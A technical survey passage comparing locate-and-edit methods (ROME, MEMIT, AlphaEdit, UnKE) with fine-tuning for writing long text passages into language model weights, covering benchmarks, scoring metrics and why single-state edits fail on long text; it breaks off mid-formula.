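# Writing long passages into a language model's weights: locate-and-edit methods compared with gradient fine-tuning

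## What it means to write a passage into a model, and how it is tested

Unstructured knowledge editing changes a trained language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to store a new passage of free text. The weights stay fixed after training, and so do the model's gaps and errors. Researchers first edited in single short facts, written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Rishi Sunak). Most of what people would want to add to a model is running text that nobody has broken into such triples. Users can paste the text into the prompt whenever a question requires it, which leaves the weights unchanged. Editing is used when the model should give the passage even though the prompt contains only the question.

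*Everything is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical request, which pairs a question about Charles Strachey's main contributions to British politics and law in the nineteenth century with a target answer of just over 100 words. According to the target answer, Strachey, the fourth Baron O'Hagan, was the Liberal member of Parliament for Nottingham from 1868 to 1874, argued for social reform and workers' rights, and served as a Queen's Counsel and a justice of the peace. This career is invented (the real fourth baron was a twentieth-century politician), which makes it suitable for the test because a model is very unlikely to have learned it in training.

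After the edit, the model should answer the question with this passage, which researchers score as edit success. It should still give the passage when someone rewords the question (the paraphrase score), and its answers to all other questions should stay the same (locality).

### The parts of the network that editing touches

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Strachey passage comes to perhaps 130 of them. Each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta that many of the experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector that stands for token $t$ after layer $l$ is that token's hidden state, $h_t^l$. Each layer produces it by adding two things to the hidden state from the layer below:

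$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

The term $a_t^l$ is the output of attention, which in these models brings in information only from earlier tokens. The tenth token, for example, can draw on the nine before it but not on the eleventh. The last token of a question is therefore the only question token whose hidden state can reflect the whole question. That hidden state is a natural place to intervene because every word of the answer can also draw on it.

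The term $m_t^l$ comes from the feed-forward block, which handles each token separately. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, write it as

$$m_t^l = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ expands it, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and $W_{\text{out}}$ shrinks the result back to the size of a hidden state. (Llama models have an additional gating matrix in the expansion step, which doesn't affect what follows.) $W_{\text{out}}$, the down-projection, is the usual target of edits. In one layer of Llama-3-8B it holds about 59 million weights, less than 1% of the model. Researchers often treat this matrix as a lookup table in which the input vector is a key and the output vector is a value. Editing a fact then means changing the matrix so that one key returns a different value while all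 the other keys return the same values as before.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a whole passage $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ after a question $X$ is therefore a product:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Products like this shrink quickly. If the model gives each of 130 tokens a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole passage is $0.99^{130}$, or about 0.27. At 0.9 per token, it is roughly one in a million. Researchers usually test at a temperature close to zero, meaning that the model takes the most probable token at each step. The right token then only has to rank first, but it must do so at every step of the passage, whereas a short fact requires this for only a few tokens. A single wrong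 token also changes the context for everything after it.

Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting numbers to reduce some measure of error, called the loss. The computer works out which direction to move each number to lower the loss, moves them all a small step in those directions, and repeats.

### Two things one can aim for

Locate-and-edit methods aim at a hidden state. They start by freezing all the weights and searching for a vector $\delta$ that, when added to the hidden state of one chosen token at one chosen layer, makes the model produce the passage:

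$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log P_{f(h_t + \delta)}(Y \mid X)$$

The subscript means that the network $f$ runs as usual except that $h_t + \delta$ replaces $h_t$. The model's weights are still unchanged at this point. The method then alters some of them so that the network produces $h_t + \delta^*$ by itself when given the question. This step fits vectors and does not use the words of the passage directly. It aims to make the squared distance between the actual and target hidden states small while keeping the layer's output on other inputs close to what it was.

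Gradient fine-tuning aims at the text. It adjusts weights $\theta$ by gradient descent to lower the average negative log-probability of the passage's tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1};\, \theta)$$

Some researchers train on the passage without a question, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in their experiments in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*. This removes $X$ from the formula.

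Despite their names, both families may use gradients. The search for $\delta^*$ uses gradient descent on nearly the same loss as fine-tuning, but with 4,096 unknowns instead of millions. Some locate-and-edit methods then solve for the weight change exactly with algebra, while others find it by gradient descent as well. The families differ in what the weights have to fit, which is a vector in locate-and-edit methods and a sequence of words in fine-tuning. A locate-and-edit method can therefore fail because no single $\delta$ makes the model produce 130 tokens correctly, or because the updated weights don't quite produce the target vector. Fine-tuning has no intermediate target to miss, but in its plain form its loss has no term that limits changes to the rest of the model.

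Fine-tuning methods also differ in which weights they train. Full-parameter fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Localized fine-tuning adjusts one layer or one matrix, such as a down-projection, and freezes the rest. Adapter methods freeze all the original weights and train small additional matrices. The best known is LoRA, which replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$) is 8, the adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. AdaLoRA is a variant that divides a total rank budget among the matrices.

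Results for one of these kinds of fine-tuning do not carry over to the others. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) compared localized and adapter fine-tuning on passages in detail, but left out full-parameter fine-tuning, citing limited computing resources.

### The test passages

The oldest of the test sets is *AKEW* (Assessing Knowledge Editing in the Wild), by Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024). They started from two existing collections of short false facts, CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, and had ChatGPT write a Wikipedia-style paragraph around each fact. One paragraph treats as true the claim that the Italian truck maker Iveco produced the iPhone 5. It introduces Iveco and its lorries, then describes the phone's Lightning connector and A6 chip. ChatGPT checked each paragraph against its fact, and the researchers removed the mismatches by hand. For the third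 subset, WikiUpdate, they searched Wikidata for facts that had really changed after April 2021 and used the opening summaries of the relevant Wikipedia pages as passages.

AKEW originally tested whether a model had learned a single fact from a paragraph. Wu and colleagues trained the model on the paragraph, asked it about the fact (for example, who produced the iPhone 5), and counted correct answers. They did not paraphrase the questions or test locality. Later researchers kept the paragraphs but required the model to reproduce the whole text.

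UnKEBench included that task from the start. Deng and colleagues took 1,000 texts from ConflictQA, a collection built to contradict what language models have already learned. For each text, ChatGPT wrote a question, a rewording of it, and several short sub-questions with answers of at most 15 tokens. The researchers used a separate embedding model to check how well each question matched its text, and had ChatGPT try again when the match was too poor. In one sample, the question asks for George Rankin's occupation and the rewording asks what he does for a living. The 85-word passage describes his terms on the city council, his election as a state representative and his causes, then concludes that he is a political figure. Not every text is plainly false; one that Jiang and colleagues reprint is mostly textbook biology about how cone cells let animals see colours.

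Both sets consist of encyclopedic prose, so Jiang and colleagues built EditEverything to cover other kinds of text, with passages of up to 458 tokens. They took the maths solutions, Python problems and chemistry answers from existing datasets, and used GPT-4o to invent news items and poems that would be new to any model. One maths sample asks for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, and the passage to write in is a full derivation ending in 10,000. Any current model can already do that sum, so the edit adds a particular wording rather than new knowledge.

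| Test set | Items | Length of passages | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKEW, CounterFact part | 975 | 73.9 on average | ChatGPT, around one false fact |
| AKEW, MQuAKE-CF part | 436 | 76.3 on average | ChatGPT, around one false fact |
| AKEW, WikiUpdate part | 1,067 | 198.6 on average | Wikipedia summaries |
| UnKEBench | 1,000 | 85 to 140 words in printed samples | ConflictQA |
| EditEverything | no total given | up to 458 tokens | maths, code, chemistry, news, poetry |

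Wu and colleagues do not give the unit for their average lengths, but it is probably words or something close, since the Iveco paragraph has 77 words. Jiang and colleagues say the longest AKEW passage has 156 tokens, but this can be true only of the two parts written by ChatGPT, which are the only parts they use. Most published results on AKEW therefore concern passages at the short end of the range.

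None of these sets tested locality well. Researchers had mostly relied on a few multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, whose scores barely change after an edit. Xiong and colleagues extended two of the sets by adding three locality items for every passage: a related document, a random document, and a short fact from an older editing benchmark. The related document is a block of Wikipedia text on a similar subject that shares no entity-and-relation pair with the passage. The random document is drawn from Wikipedia outside the 100 blocks closest to the question. The documents average a little under 120 words and the short facts about 8. The extended sets are UnKEBench-Loc, with 1,000 passages, and AKEW-Loc (CF), with 975. "CF" stands for CounterFact, the only part of AKEW that comes with reworded questions.

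In the standard procedure, researchers edit one passage into the model, ask the model the test questions, and restore the original weights before the next passage. The scores therefore apply to a model edited with only one new text. Batch editing, which writes many passages in a single update, and sequential editing, which writes them one after another into the same model, are both harder.

### How the scores work

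Suppose the passage is the single sentence "He represented Nottingham for the Liberal Party from 1868." One edited model outputs "He represented Bristol for the Conservative Party from 1868 onward," and another outputs "From 1868 Nottingham had him as its Liberal MP."

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. The Bristol answer shares seven words with the passage in this way (he, represented, for, the, party, from, 1868). Seven of its ten words match, so precision is 0.70. The match covers seven of the passage's nine words, so recall is 0.78. ROUGE-L, in the form Zhou and colleagues report, is the harmonic mean of the two:

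$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.70 \times 0.78}{0.70 + 0.78} \approx 0.74$$

The other answer has both facts right, but its longest match is only two words ("Nottingham" followed by "Liberal"), and it scores 0.22. The papers multiply these scores by 100, so the wrong answer gets 74 and the right one 22.

BLEU is even stricter about phrasing. It counts how many of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the passage, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and penalises answers that are too short. The Bristol answer shares seven of its ten single words, four of its nine pairs, one of its eight triples and none of its runs of four with the passage, so its plain BLEU score is zero. On a passage of normal length, BLEU and ROUGE-L usually rise and fall together, and most comparisons report only ROUGE-L.

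The other score in general use is meant to look past wording. An encoder, a small network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into one vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

With two-number vectors, $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ would score $24/25 = 0.96$, and $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$ would score 0. Papers in this field call this score the "BERT Score", after an earlier metric that compares two texts token by token. Deng and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both compute it with a sentence encoder, so "embedding similarity" is a more accurate name. By default, the encoder reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text, so an error near the end of a 458-token passage may not affect the score.

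Before any edit, Llama-3-8B already scores 63.18 for embedding similarity on UnKEBench, because an answer with the right topic and genre scores as similar to the passage even when its details are wrong. A score of 80 is therefore 46% of the way from the unedited model's score to that of a perfect copy. The unedited model's ROUGE-L score is lower, at 23.67, which leaves more room to tell methods apart. The starting score also varies between tests. On the CounterFact passages, the unedited model's embedding similarity is 64.03 for the original question but only 40.20 for the reworded one.

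Locality uses the same two measures with a different reference text. Xiong and colleagues compare the edited model's answer to an unrelated question with the answer it gave before the edit, so the unedited model scores 100. Both harmless rewording and new errors lower the score, so a locality of 80 does not necessarily mean the model has lost a fifth of its other knowledge.

The overall score is the plain average of edit success, paraphrase score and locality. For the unedited Llama-3-8B on UnKEBench-Loc, in embedding similarity, that comes to

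$$\frac{63.18 + 62.73 + 100}{3} = 75.30$$

The overall score is hard to interpret without its three components. A model that has learned nothing scores 75.30, and locality alone contributes a third of a perfect total. An edit that made the model recite the passage perfectly under both wordings but lowered locality to 26 would score almost the same.

### What similarity to the passage leaves out

The most direct problem is that a fluent answer on the right subject scores well even when its facts are wrong. Deng and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT, two locate-and-edit methods designed for short facts, to write UnKEBench passages into Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the edited models' answers averaged about 76 in embedding similarity. For the Strachey question, the model edited with ROME gives him a key role in passing the Reform Act of 1832, and the model edited with MEMIT gives his birth year as 1796.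 Both answers mention law and parliamentary reform, but their printed text does not mention Nottingham, the Liberal Party or the years 1868 to 1874.

Deng and colleagues checked their scores against human judgement. Three annotators rated 36 answers from each of five methods for correctness, similarity and coherence, and the ratings correlated with the automatic scores at above 0.9 in nearly every case. However, the reported p-values match a correlation over five data points, which suggests that the comparison used one average per method rather than a score for each answer. Two of the five methods had also collapsed almost completely, with embedding similarities of 2.56 and 11.63, and any sensible measure would rank them lowest. The check makes it credible that the scores separate good methods from broken ones, but it is no evidence that the score of a single answer tracks that answer's accuracy.

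The scores can also penalise a correct answer. Someone who asks for George Rankin's occupation would be happy with "politician", but the test requires all 85 words. In a maths item that Jiang and colleagues print as a case study, the question gives $\log_x(y^3) = 2$ and asks for $\log_y(x^4)$. The correct answer is 6, but the target passage misapplies the reciprocal rule and arrives at 3/8. Two of the edited models in the case study answer 6, and the scoring treats them as failed edits, while the model edited with AnyEdit reproduces the 3/8. That scoring is right if the aim is to write in a given text, but it means that high scores on such items measure copying rather than mathematical knowledge.

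Research on short facts has shown that an editing method's results can depend heavily on how they are scored. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editing methods on the CounterFact facts in GPT-J, an older six-billion-weight model. MEMIT ranked first when they tested whether the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one, and last when they checked the answer token by token. Searching the generated text for the expected word could also credit an answer wrongly. One model's answer about where Alcide De Gasperi worked counted as correct because it later mentioned that he was born in Rome. *The Mirage of Model Editing*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues, found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The worst testing fault it identified was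 teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks only the next token. The passage tests avoid this fault because the model has to write the entire answer unaided.

A more basic problem is that reciting a text and being able to use the facts in it are different abilities. A model may recite the passage in response to one question but be unable to use its information to answer any other. The paraphrase score tests for this only in part, because the question is reworded but the expected answer is still the full passage. A fuller test needs questions about single facts, such as which constituency Strachey represented. Deng and colleagues included one such measure, FactScore, which uses the sub-questions. Zhou and colleagues made such questions their main test. They found that models edited with two locate-and-edit methods known for near-perfect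 recitation answered them about as badly as models that had never seen the passage.

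## Editing through one hidden state, and why it fails on long text

Most later locate-and-edit methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor, MEMIT. Both date from 2022 and write short facts, such as the false claim that the Space Needle is in Paris, by changing the down-projection in one or more layers.

### Choosing the token and the layer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They first ran the model normally on a prompt about the Space Needle's location, which it answers with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the model likely to answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state, for one token at one layer, to its value from the normal run. If the probability of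 "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state matters for recalling the fact.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward blocks (6.6 points at the peak, compared with 1.6 for attention), while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

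ROME edits one middle layer at the subject's last token. In GPT-J, the default is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). MEMIT uses the same token but spreads the edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J).

### Finding the change to the hidden state

The next step is to find δ, the change to that hidden state. In MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, minimise

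$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log P_{f(h+\delta)}\big(o \mid x_j \oplus p\big)$$

where $o$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt and $x_j$ is a short piece of random text placed in front of it. Averaging over several openings makes δ less dependent on one exact context. ROME also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", because the Space Needle should still be a tower after it has moved to Paris. ROME searches for a new output of the feed-forward block instead of a new hidden state, but the hidden state is a sum that includes this output, so adding δ to either has the same effect.

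For a passage, $o$ is the whole text, but the search for δ is still limited. In the settings Jiang and colleagues list for Llama-3-8B, the search runs for 25 gradient steps, and the norm of δ is capped at four times that of the original hidden state.

### Writing the change into the matrix

For the key $k$ at the chosen token, the down-projection $W$ currently returns $Wk$, and it should return $v = Wk + \delta$. Its outputs for the keys $k_x$ of ordinary text should barely change. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, write the two requirements as one least-squares problem:

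$$W^* = \arg\min_{W'}\; \lVert W'k - v\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \lVert W'k_x - Wk_x\rVert^2$$

If $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, the first term equals $\lVert \Delta k - \delta\rVert^2$. The second depends on ordinary keys only through the matrix $C = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k_x k_x^T]$, which summarises how often and how strongly they point in each direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta(C + kk^T) = \delta k^T$, and therefore

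$$W^* = W + \delta k^T (C + kk^T)^{-1}$$

No further gradient descent is necessary. Researchers estimate $C$ by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text, because nobody has a list of the keys behind everything a model knows. The weight λ sets how much preservation counts and is typically 15,000 in MEMIT.

An example with two-number vectors shows what the formula does. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, $k = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 2)$. Then

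$$C + kk^T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the key $(1, 0)$, the new matrix adds $(0, 1)$ to the old output. This is only half of δ, but it is the best compromise under this objective. If a fraction $f$ of δ is added, the writing error is $4(1-f)^2$ and the damage to preserved outputs is $4f^2$. Their total is 4 when $f$ is 0 or 1, and falls to its minimum of 2 when $f$ is 1/2. The outputs for other inputs change to the extent that those inputs overlap with $k$. The output for $(0, 1)$ stays the same, while the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by $(0, 0.6)$.

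In general, the fraction of δ that arrives is $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^T C^{-1} k$. In the example, dividing the weight on preservation by ten would raise this fraction to 91%, and multiplying it by ten would lower it to 9%.

The fraction is also close to half in a real model. The average of $k_x^T\,(\mathbb{E}[k_x k_x^T])^{-1} k_x$ over the sample always equals the number of entries in a key, which is 14,336 for Llama-3-8B. With λ at 15,000, $s$ therefore averages about 0.96, and a key with that value receives 49% of its δ. The value of $s$ for a particular subject's key could be well above or below this average.

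MEMIT makes up some of the shortfall by editing several layers in turn, starting with the lowest. The target is a hidden state $z$ at the highest edited layer $L$. At each layer $l$, MEMIT asks for the share

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

and then runs the model again to measure how much of the gap remains. If each of five layers delivered half of what the formula asked for, and their contributions simply added up, about three quarters of δ would arrive by the end.

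The formula also extends to batches. The keys become the columns of a matrix $K$ and the changes the columns of $R$, which gives $\Delta = RK^T(C + KK^T)^{-1}$. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 short facts into GPT-J this way. The edited model answered 96.7% of the original prompts correctly and 89.7% of the reworded ones. When they applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, the first figure was 21.0%. (Success rates of this kind can be generous, given what Yang and colleagues found about how researchers test short facts.)

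### The exact version and the projected version

ROME makes no compromise on the new fact. It requires $W^*k = v$ exactly and minimises the damage to other outputs under that condition:

$$W^* = W + \frac{\delta\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

In the two-number example, the update now delivers all of δ, but the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by $(0, 1.2)$, twice as far as before. For one fact and one layer, ROME's update is the least-squares update multiplied by $(1+s)/s$. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective that combines preserving old outputs with memorising new ones. MEMIT is not exact because it has to handle batches, and thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains.

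Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade-off between writing and preserving. Their method looks for directions that the preserved keys do not use. If all the preserved keys lay along $(0, 1)$, for example, a change to the matrix that responded only to the first coordinate would leave their outputs alone. AlphaEdit stacks the preserved keys into a matrix $K_0$, finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ whose eigenvalues are zero, and builds from them a matrix $P$ that projects onto the unused directions. Multiplying any update by $P$ then guarantees that $\Delta P K_0 = 0$. For a first edit, the result is

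$$\Delta = \delta k^T P\,(kk^T P + I)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ replaces $C$ and comes from a penalty on the size of the update. Later edits add another term that protects the keys of earlier edits. But AlphaEdit cannot use the part of $k$ that overlaps with preserved keys. If the preserved keys lie along $(0, 1)$, the key $(1, 0)$ receives half of δ, but the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives only 26%.

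The guarantee is approximate in practice. Real eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat any up to 0.01 as zero, and they take $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts rather than from everything the model knows. When they wrote 2,000 short CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B one after another, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, AlphaEdit scored 67.9, better than MEMIT's 51.6 but well below the unedited model's 89.5.

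AlphaEdit therefore helps most when many edits interfere with one another, but even a single passage is a problem. Jiang and colleagues edited single UnKEBench passages into Llama-3-8B and measured ROUGE-L scores of 23.74 for ROME, 26.59 for AlphaEdit and 30.49 for MEMIT, compared with 23.67 for the unedited model.

### Three explanations for the failure on passages

Jiang and colleagues favour the explanation that one hidden state has to control too much text. Changing "Tokyo" to "Paris" in an answer about the Olympics takes a single token, whereas adding a function to a program may require consistent changes across many lines. They also argue, more specifically, that the target text is improbable before the edit and that the edited state's influence fades with distance.

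One experiment on improbability used MEMIT to edit 200 sampled items from each category of knowledge into Llama-3-8B. Before the edit, text in varied formats, such as code and maths, was less probable than short facts, and its edits succeeded less often. When the starting probability is low, δ has to cause a larger shift. However, length itself almost always lowers a text's probability, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of improbability from that of length.

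To study distance, they cut the same texts off at various lengths and measured how much disturbing the input changed the probability of the output. Both this change and the success rate of edits fell as the texts got longer. The measurement has a similar weakness, because the probability of a long text is tiny with or without the disturbance, so it has little room to change. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity more directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They traced the loss at the last token back to the hidden states of earlier tokens and found that sensitivity fell roughly exponentially with distance, though their plots show one selected sample. An edited state can also influence a distant word indirectly, by helping to produce the words in between, which the model then reads as context.

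The clearest result comes from Jiang and colleagues, who plotted scores on long EditEverything samples against the number of target tokens. Scores for MEMIT and AlphaEdit fell sharply beyond about 30 tokens. In their introduction, they give the limit as 100 tokens. The Strachey passage, at about 130 tokens, exceeds both limits.

Predictability seems to matter as well. Tian and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B edited with MEMIT averaged a BLEU score of 42.61 on EditEverything but only 24.76 on UnKEBench, although the EditEverything texts are generally longer. Within EditEverything, it scored 41.06 on maths solutions and 27.21 on invented poems. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, which scored 75.91 and 40.22. The steps of a maths solution are easier to guess than the lines of a new poem, which supports the argument about improbable targets. Some of the difference may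 also come from wording the models would have used without the edit.

### How much the "efficacy barrier" proves

Jiang and colleagues turn their explanation into a formal proposition. For $N$ passages $Y_i$ with questions $X_i$, they state that the success rate of any single-token edit has the upper bound

$$\eta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}\Big(P_{f(h+\delta)}(Y_i \mid X_i) - \max_{Y' \neq Y_i} P_{f(h+\delta)}(Y' \mid X_i)\Big)$$

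The sign is +1 when the passage is the most probable of all possible outputs and −1 when some other text is more probable. Taken literally, the formula for η can't give an upper bound on the success rate. If δ works for 60 passages out of 100, η is $(60 - 40)/100 = 0.2$, while the success rate is 0.6.

The obvious repair is to count failures as 0, which makes η the share of passages that become the model's most probable output once δ is inserted. This is the definition of efficacy in the same paper's appendix, applied to a model with δ inserted by hand. The proposition then claims only that weights trained to imitate δ cannot do better than δ itself. That is plausible, but the formula includes neither the length of the text nor the size of the hidden state, so it gives no reason for η to fall at 30 tokens or any other length. The proofs in the appendix concern the information-theoretic case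 for editing in chunks. The evidence for a barrier therefore comes from the length experiment, not the proposition.

Other results make a hard limit near 30 tokens unlikely. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying 130 of them takes at most about 2,200 bits, and a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,000. UnKE shows that the frozen upper layers can often decode a whole passage from one vector, which the capacity calculation alone does not establish. UnKE also sets a single hidden state, then trains an entire layer to produce it, and its ROUGE-L score on the UnKEBench passages is 93.33.

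The failure may come from the step that turns δ into a weight update. A rough copy of the target state can be enough to produce one or two answer tokens but still cause an error somewhere in a 130-token passage. AnyEdit's results fit this explanation. It keeps MEMIT's closed-form update but uses each hidden state to produce a chunk of at most 40 tokens, and it scores 92.96.

The weight update may still be at fault even though ROME, which imposes its constraint exactly, does no better than MEMIT. The constraint holds exactly only for a key averaged over many random openings, and the key produced by the question will differ from it. ROME also edits at the subject's last token, which usually comes before the end of the question. A direct test would be to add δ directly to the hidden state and score the answer before changing any weights. If the model then recited the passage, the fault would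 lie in the update.

### Whether the edit is in the wrong place

Deng and colleagues looked for the cause in the choice of token and layer. In a test on short facts from a set called KEBench, they moved the edit from the subject's last token to the last token of the question. Accuracy, in percent, fell steeply:

| Method and question | Edit at the subject | Edit at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
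| ROME, original question | 77.9 | 44.1 |
| ROME, reworded question | 68.4 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, original question | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT, reworded question | 64.3 | 27.1 |

ROME and MEMIT thus depend heavily on someone marking the subject, and passages don't always have one. The subject is easy to find in the question about Charles Strachey, but a request for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers has no obvious subject. UnKE edits successfully at the end of the question, so that position is not inherently a bad place to edit. The drop may occur because the key at that token reflects the wording of the entire question. That would explain why accuracy fell proportionally more on reworded questions, for which the edited model produces a different key from the one stored.

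To test the choice of layer, Deng and colleagues ran MEMIT on blocks of five consecutive layers and varied where the block started. Neither the success rate on short facts nor the embedding similarity on UnKEBench passages changed much. They concluded that models spread knowledge across the network instead of keeping it in a few early feed-forward layers, and cited *Does Localization Inform Editing?* in support.

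The experiment shows that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layers to edit. It is weaker evidence about where knowledge is stored, because an edit can work at any layer from which a suitable vector still reaches the output. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, so they would have expected similar results across those layers. On passages, the curve may be flat only because MEMIT does badly whichever layer it starts from.

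### Extracting short facts first

Since ROME and MEMIT work well on single facts, one workaround is to break the passage into triples and edit those into the model. In *AKEW*, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT extract every triple from each paragraph. From a paragraph about Rishi Sunak, ChatGPT extracted his date of birth, that he is a British politician, and that he has served as prime minister. They edited the triples into GPT-J and then asked it about the one fact the paragraph was meant to teach.

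On the CounterFact paragraphs, ROME's accuracy was 99.59% when given the fact as a triple and 16.72% when given the extracted triples. MEMIT's accuracy fell from 99.49% to 16.31%. On WikiUpdate, which has longer passages with more triples, both methods scored just over 2%. Training a LoRA adapter on the raw CounterFact paragraph gave 17.85%.

Some of the loss happens before any editing, when the paragraph is reduced to triples. Wu and colleagues also tested IKE, which puts the new information in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. On CounterFact, GPT-J answered 74.15% of questions correctly with the paragraph in the prompt but only 47.08% with the triples. When they examined 100 failed MEMIT edits, however, they attributed 22 to extraction, because the needed triple was incomplete (14) or ambiguous (8). In the other 78, the edit itself had failed. The model gave its old answer in 19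 of these cases and an irrelevant one in 59.

Wu and colleagues blame the large number of related triples in each edit. MEMIT's formulas suggest why this would be harmful. MEMIT computes a key from random openings followed by the subject's name, so all three facts about Sunak have the same key but different changes δ. The least-squares solution can return only one vector for that key, close to a scaled average of the three targets. In the two-number example, writing $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$ under the key $(1, 0)$ in one batch would leave the matrix unchanged.

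The direction of a triple also matters. The test question is who heads the government of the United Kingdom, so the relevant key is the one for the United Kingdom, but all three extracted triples have Sunak as their subject.

*Conflict-Aware Knowledge Editing in the Wild* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents CAKE, a method that addresses both the ambiguity of extracted facts and the conflicts between them. CAKE first arranges the facts in a graph, where it disambiguates them, adds relations and varies their phrasing. It then builds a conflict graph that links triples whose edits would interfere. Edits can interfere even when the statements don't contradict each other. In one example, "Paris is in France" and a sentence about the importance of fashion in Parisian culture overlap in meaning but pull the weights in different directions.

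A graph-colouring algorithm gives linked triples different colours, and each colour has its own subspace of the weights, orthogonal to the others. Conflicting edits therefore change separate parts of the weights. On AKEW, Zhang and colleagues report 15.43% higher accuracy than the second-best method for Llama 3, with about the same locality as existing methods. But accuracy on AKEW measures single facts, and a model that has learned a set of triples has not learned the passage's wording or order, which are most of what there is to learn in a poem or a program.

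## Training one whole layer to reach a target state: UnKE

UnKE (Unstructured Knowledge Editing) was the first editing method designed for whole passages. Deng and colleagues posted it in May 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. Like MEMIT, it finds a target hidden state and then changes weights so the model produces that state. But it places the edit at the last token of the question, so nobody has to mark a subject, and it trains an entire layer instead of solving for a change to individual matrices. When asked about Charles Strachey, Llama-2-7B-Chat edited with UnKE reproduces the target passage word for word.

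### The two stages

UnKE divides the network at layer 7. The layers up to that point turn the question into a hidden state at its last token, and the layers above turn that state into an answer. Deng and colleagues call this hidden state a key, although it is an output of the edited layer and corresponds to the value in ROME and MEMIT.

The first stage is the usual search for $\delta^*$ with all weights frozen. It takes 25 gradient steps and is applied to $h_n^7$, the state of the question's last token (position $n$) after layer 7. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) calls the result of such a search an intermediate target.

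The second stage trains layer 7 to output $h_n^7 + \delta^*$ by itself. It adjusts both the attention weights and the feed-forward block, about 202 million weights in Llama-2-7B or 3% of the model. Let $g_\theta$ be layer 7 with weights θ, and $g_{\theta_0}$ the same layer before the edit. Let $x_{\le j}$ be the outputs of layer 6 for the first $j$ tokens of the question, and $s^i_{\le p}$ the same for the first $p$ tokens of a sampled text $i$. For one passage, the loss is

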